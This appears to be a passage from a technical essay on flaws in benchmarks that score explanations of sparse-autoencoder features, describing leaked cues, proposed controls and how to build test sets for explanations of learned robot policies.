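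The software chooses the number of marks differently for positive and negative examples. In a positive example, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. For the negatives, it counts the tokens with any activation in each positive example, averages the counts, rounds up, and puts that many marks in each negative. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30% threshold, so negatives average 3.6 marks and positives 1.9. If every negative in a run has four marks, anyone who knows this can answer "no" to texts with four marks and "yes" to the rest, and will nearly always be right.

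Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored runs covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, which had read the descriptions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

That comparison is a little unfair, because the rule was given the number of marks in the negatives. A second rule works without that number, by treating the texts with the most marks in a run as the negatives. On 500 further features, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On a small set of runs for the newer model Gemma 2, the comparison was too imprecise to show which did better. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a version of the site's software. That version also reproduced the stored order of the examples in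 every run.

Other tests have similar leaks. Neuronpedia centres its short texts on the strongest activation, so answering "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark scores 0.979. The current version of EleutherAI's software puts a mark at the same position in every negative, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. OpenAI's neuron data list the five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 was not given the order of the texts, so it couldn't have used this leak.

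Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about an explanation only if

score with the explanation > S, and score with a shuffled explanation ≤ S,

where S is the best score that any rule achieves on the same examples without reading the explanation or the text, and a shuffled explanation is one that belongs to a different feature. On a leaky test, the first condition is very hard to meet and the second very easy. If S is 0.97, an excellent scorer with 0.95 fails, while one with 0.98 passes even if it still gets 0.96 with the wrong explanations. So it makes sense to remove the leaks first and apply the requirement afterwards.

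The paper also shows how far a leak can take a rule. For any rule that uses only the marks,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + D),

where D is the largest gap between positives and negatives in how often their marks fit some pattern. Suppose all negatives have four marks and one positive in ten does. Then D is 0.9 and the best possible score is 0.95. If the marks in negatives follow the same pattern as those in positives, D is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing.

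When Chen matched the marks in this way, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, stayed within 0.001 of its earlier 0.861, so it had apparently not been using the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different cue. It accepted positive examples 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. Llama's acceptance of the same examples dropped by only about 4 points, which suggests that Gemini's drop was not just due to those examples being harder.

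The descriptions do contain information about the features. Chen cut new texts at random positions, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in them. Chen then had Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, use the descriptions to predict the activations of 49 features. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

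None of this shows that published rankings are wrong. A leak that raises every feature's score by a similar amount doesn't change their order. Jev's scores ranked the 49 features similarly on Neuronpedia's texts and on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and a test that Chen had specified in advance did not show that the leak changed the order. But the test was weak, because when Chen planted a position cue in half the features, it missed the cue in all 200 trials. In the one published comparison of two sparse autoencoders that Chen could rescore, the larger one scored 0.03 higher, and removing the mark cues changed the gap by only 0.004.

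### Features of networks that learned nothing

Even a score that depends on the explanation may not depend on what the network has learned. Chen cites two 2026 studies, by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that sparse autoencoders score close to normal ones even when they are trained on an untrained language model with random weights or given random feature directions.

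The descriptions in such a test can be accurate. An untrained network still receives a different input for each word, so one of its features may well respond to "stop" and little else. "The word 'stop'" would then describe that feature accurately but reveal nothing that the network had learned. Shuffled explanations and random networks therefore control for different things, and a researcher needs both to draw conclusions about a trained model. For a policy, the random-network control would be an untrained copy of the robot's network. If explanations of its aimless driving scored as well as explanations of the trained robot's driving, the score couldn't help researchers choose between explanations of what the robot had learned.

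### What a test set for policy explanations needs

A test set of false explanations of learned policies should start with policies whose rules are known. The earlier experiments suggest two ways to get them. One is to write the rule as a program and train a network to copy it. The other is to reward a network for following a chosen rule, as the researchers did with the loan model. Either way, someone has to confirm that the trained network follows the rule in every kind of situation the explanations mention. Some rules should be odd, such as stopping only for people in high-visibility vests, because otherwise a detector could succeed by assuming that every policy behaves sensibly.

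The true and false texts should come in pairs, and each text should be true of one policy and false of another:

| Explanation | Robot A stops for anyone within two metres | Robot B stops only if the person is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| "It stops for people in any direction" | True | False |
| "It stops only for people ahead" | False | True |

A detector that reads only the text will be right on exactly half of these four cases, whatever it has learned about style, length or vagueness, and so will one that looks only at the robot. Swapping the two robots' records should reverse every verdict, so the design includes a shuffled control. Zaman and Srivastava apply the same idea to models with different false beliefs about the capital of France. Some pairs of robots should differ only in what causes their behavior. For example, one could respond to vests and the other to human shapes, and the detector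 should be able to test both on a visitor without a vest.

The builders also need to set the tolerance for exceptions before they label anything. They could put borderline cases in a separate group to keep the main scores clear.

Balanced pairs are good for measuring recall, but they don't show how many false alarms a detector raises when most explanations are sound. To measure that, the test set needs a large second part made up of explanations that language models wrote in ordinary use, with errors at their natural rate. It has to be large because a base rate of 2% calls for a specificity of 0.998, and to be 95% confident that a detector reaches that, a tester would have to run it on about 1,500 sound explanations without a false alarm. These explanations should also cover many policies, since a detector might get 1,500 sentences about one robot all right or all wrong.

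Finally, the builders should keep some types of error out of the data that developers use to train and tune their detectors. A detector tuned on wrong distances and wrong directions might do well on new examples of both and still miss every wrong cause. The results should list each type separately, as CommitEval's do, because an average depends on how many examples of each type the builders included. In CommitEval, gpt-oss-20B caught 80% of the altered messages overall but only about half of the wrong purposes.
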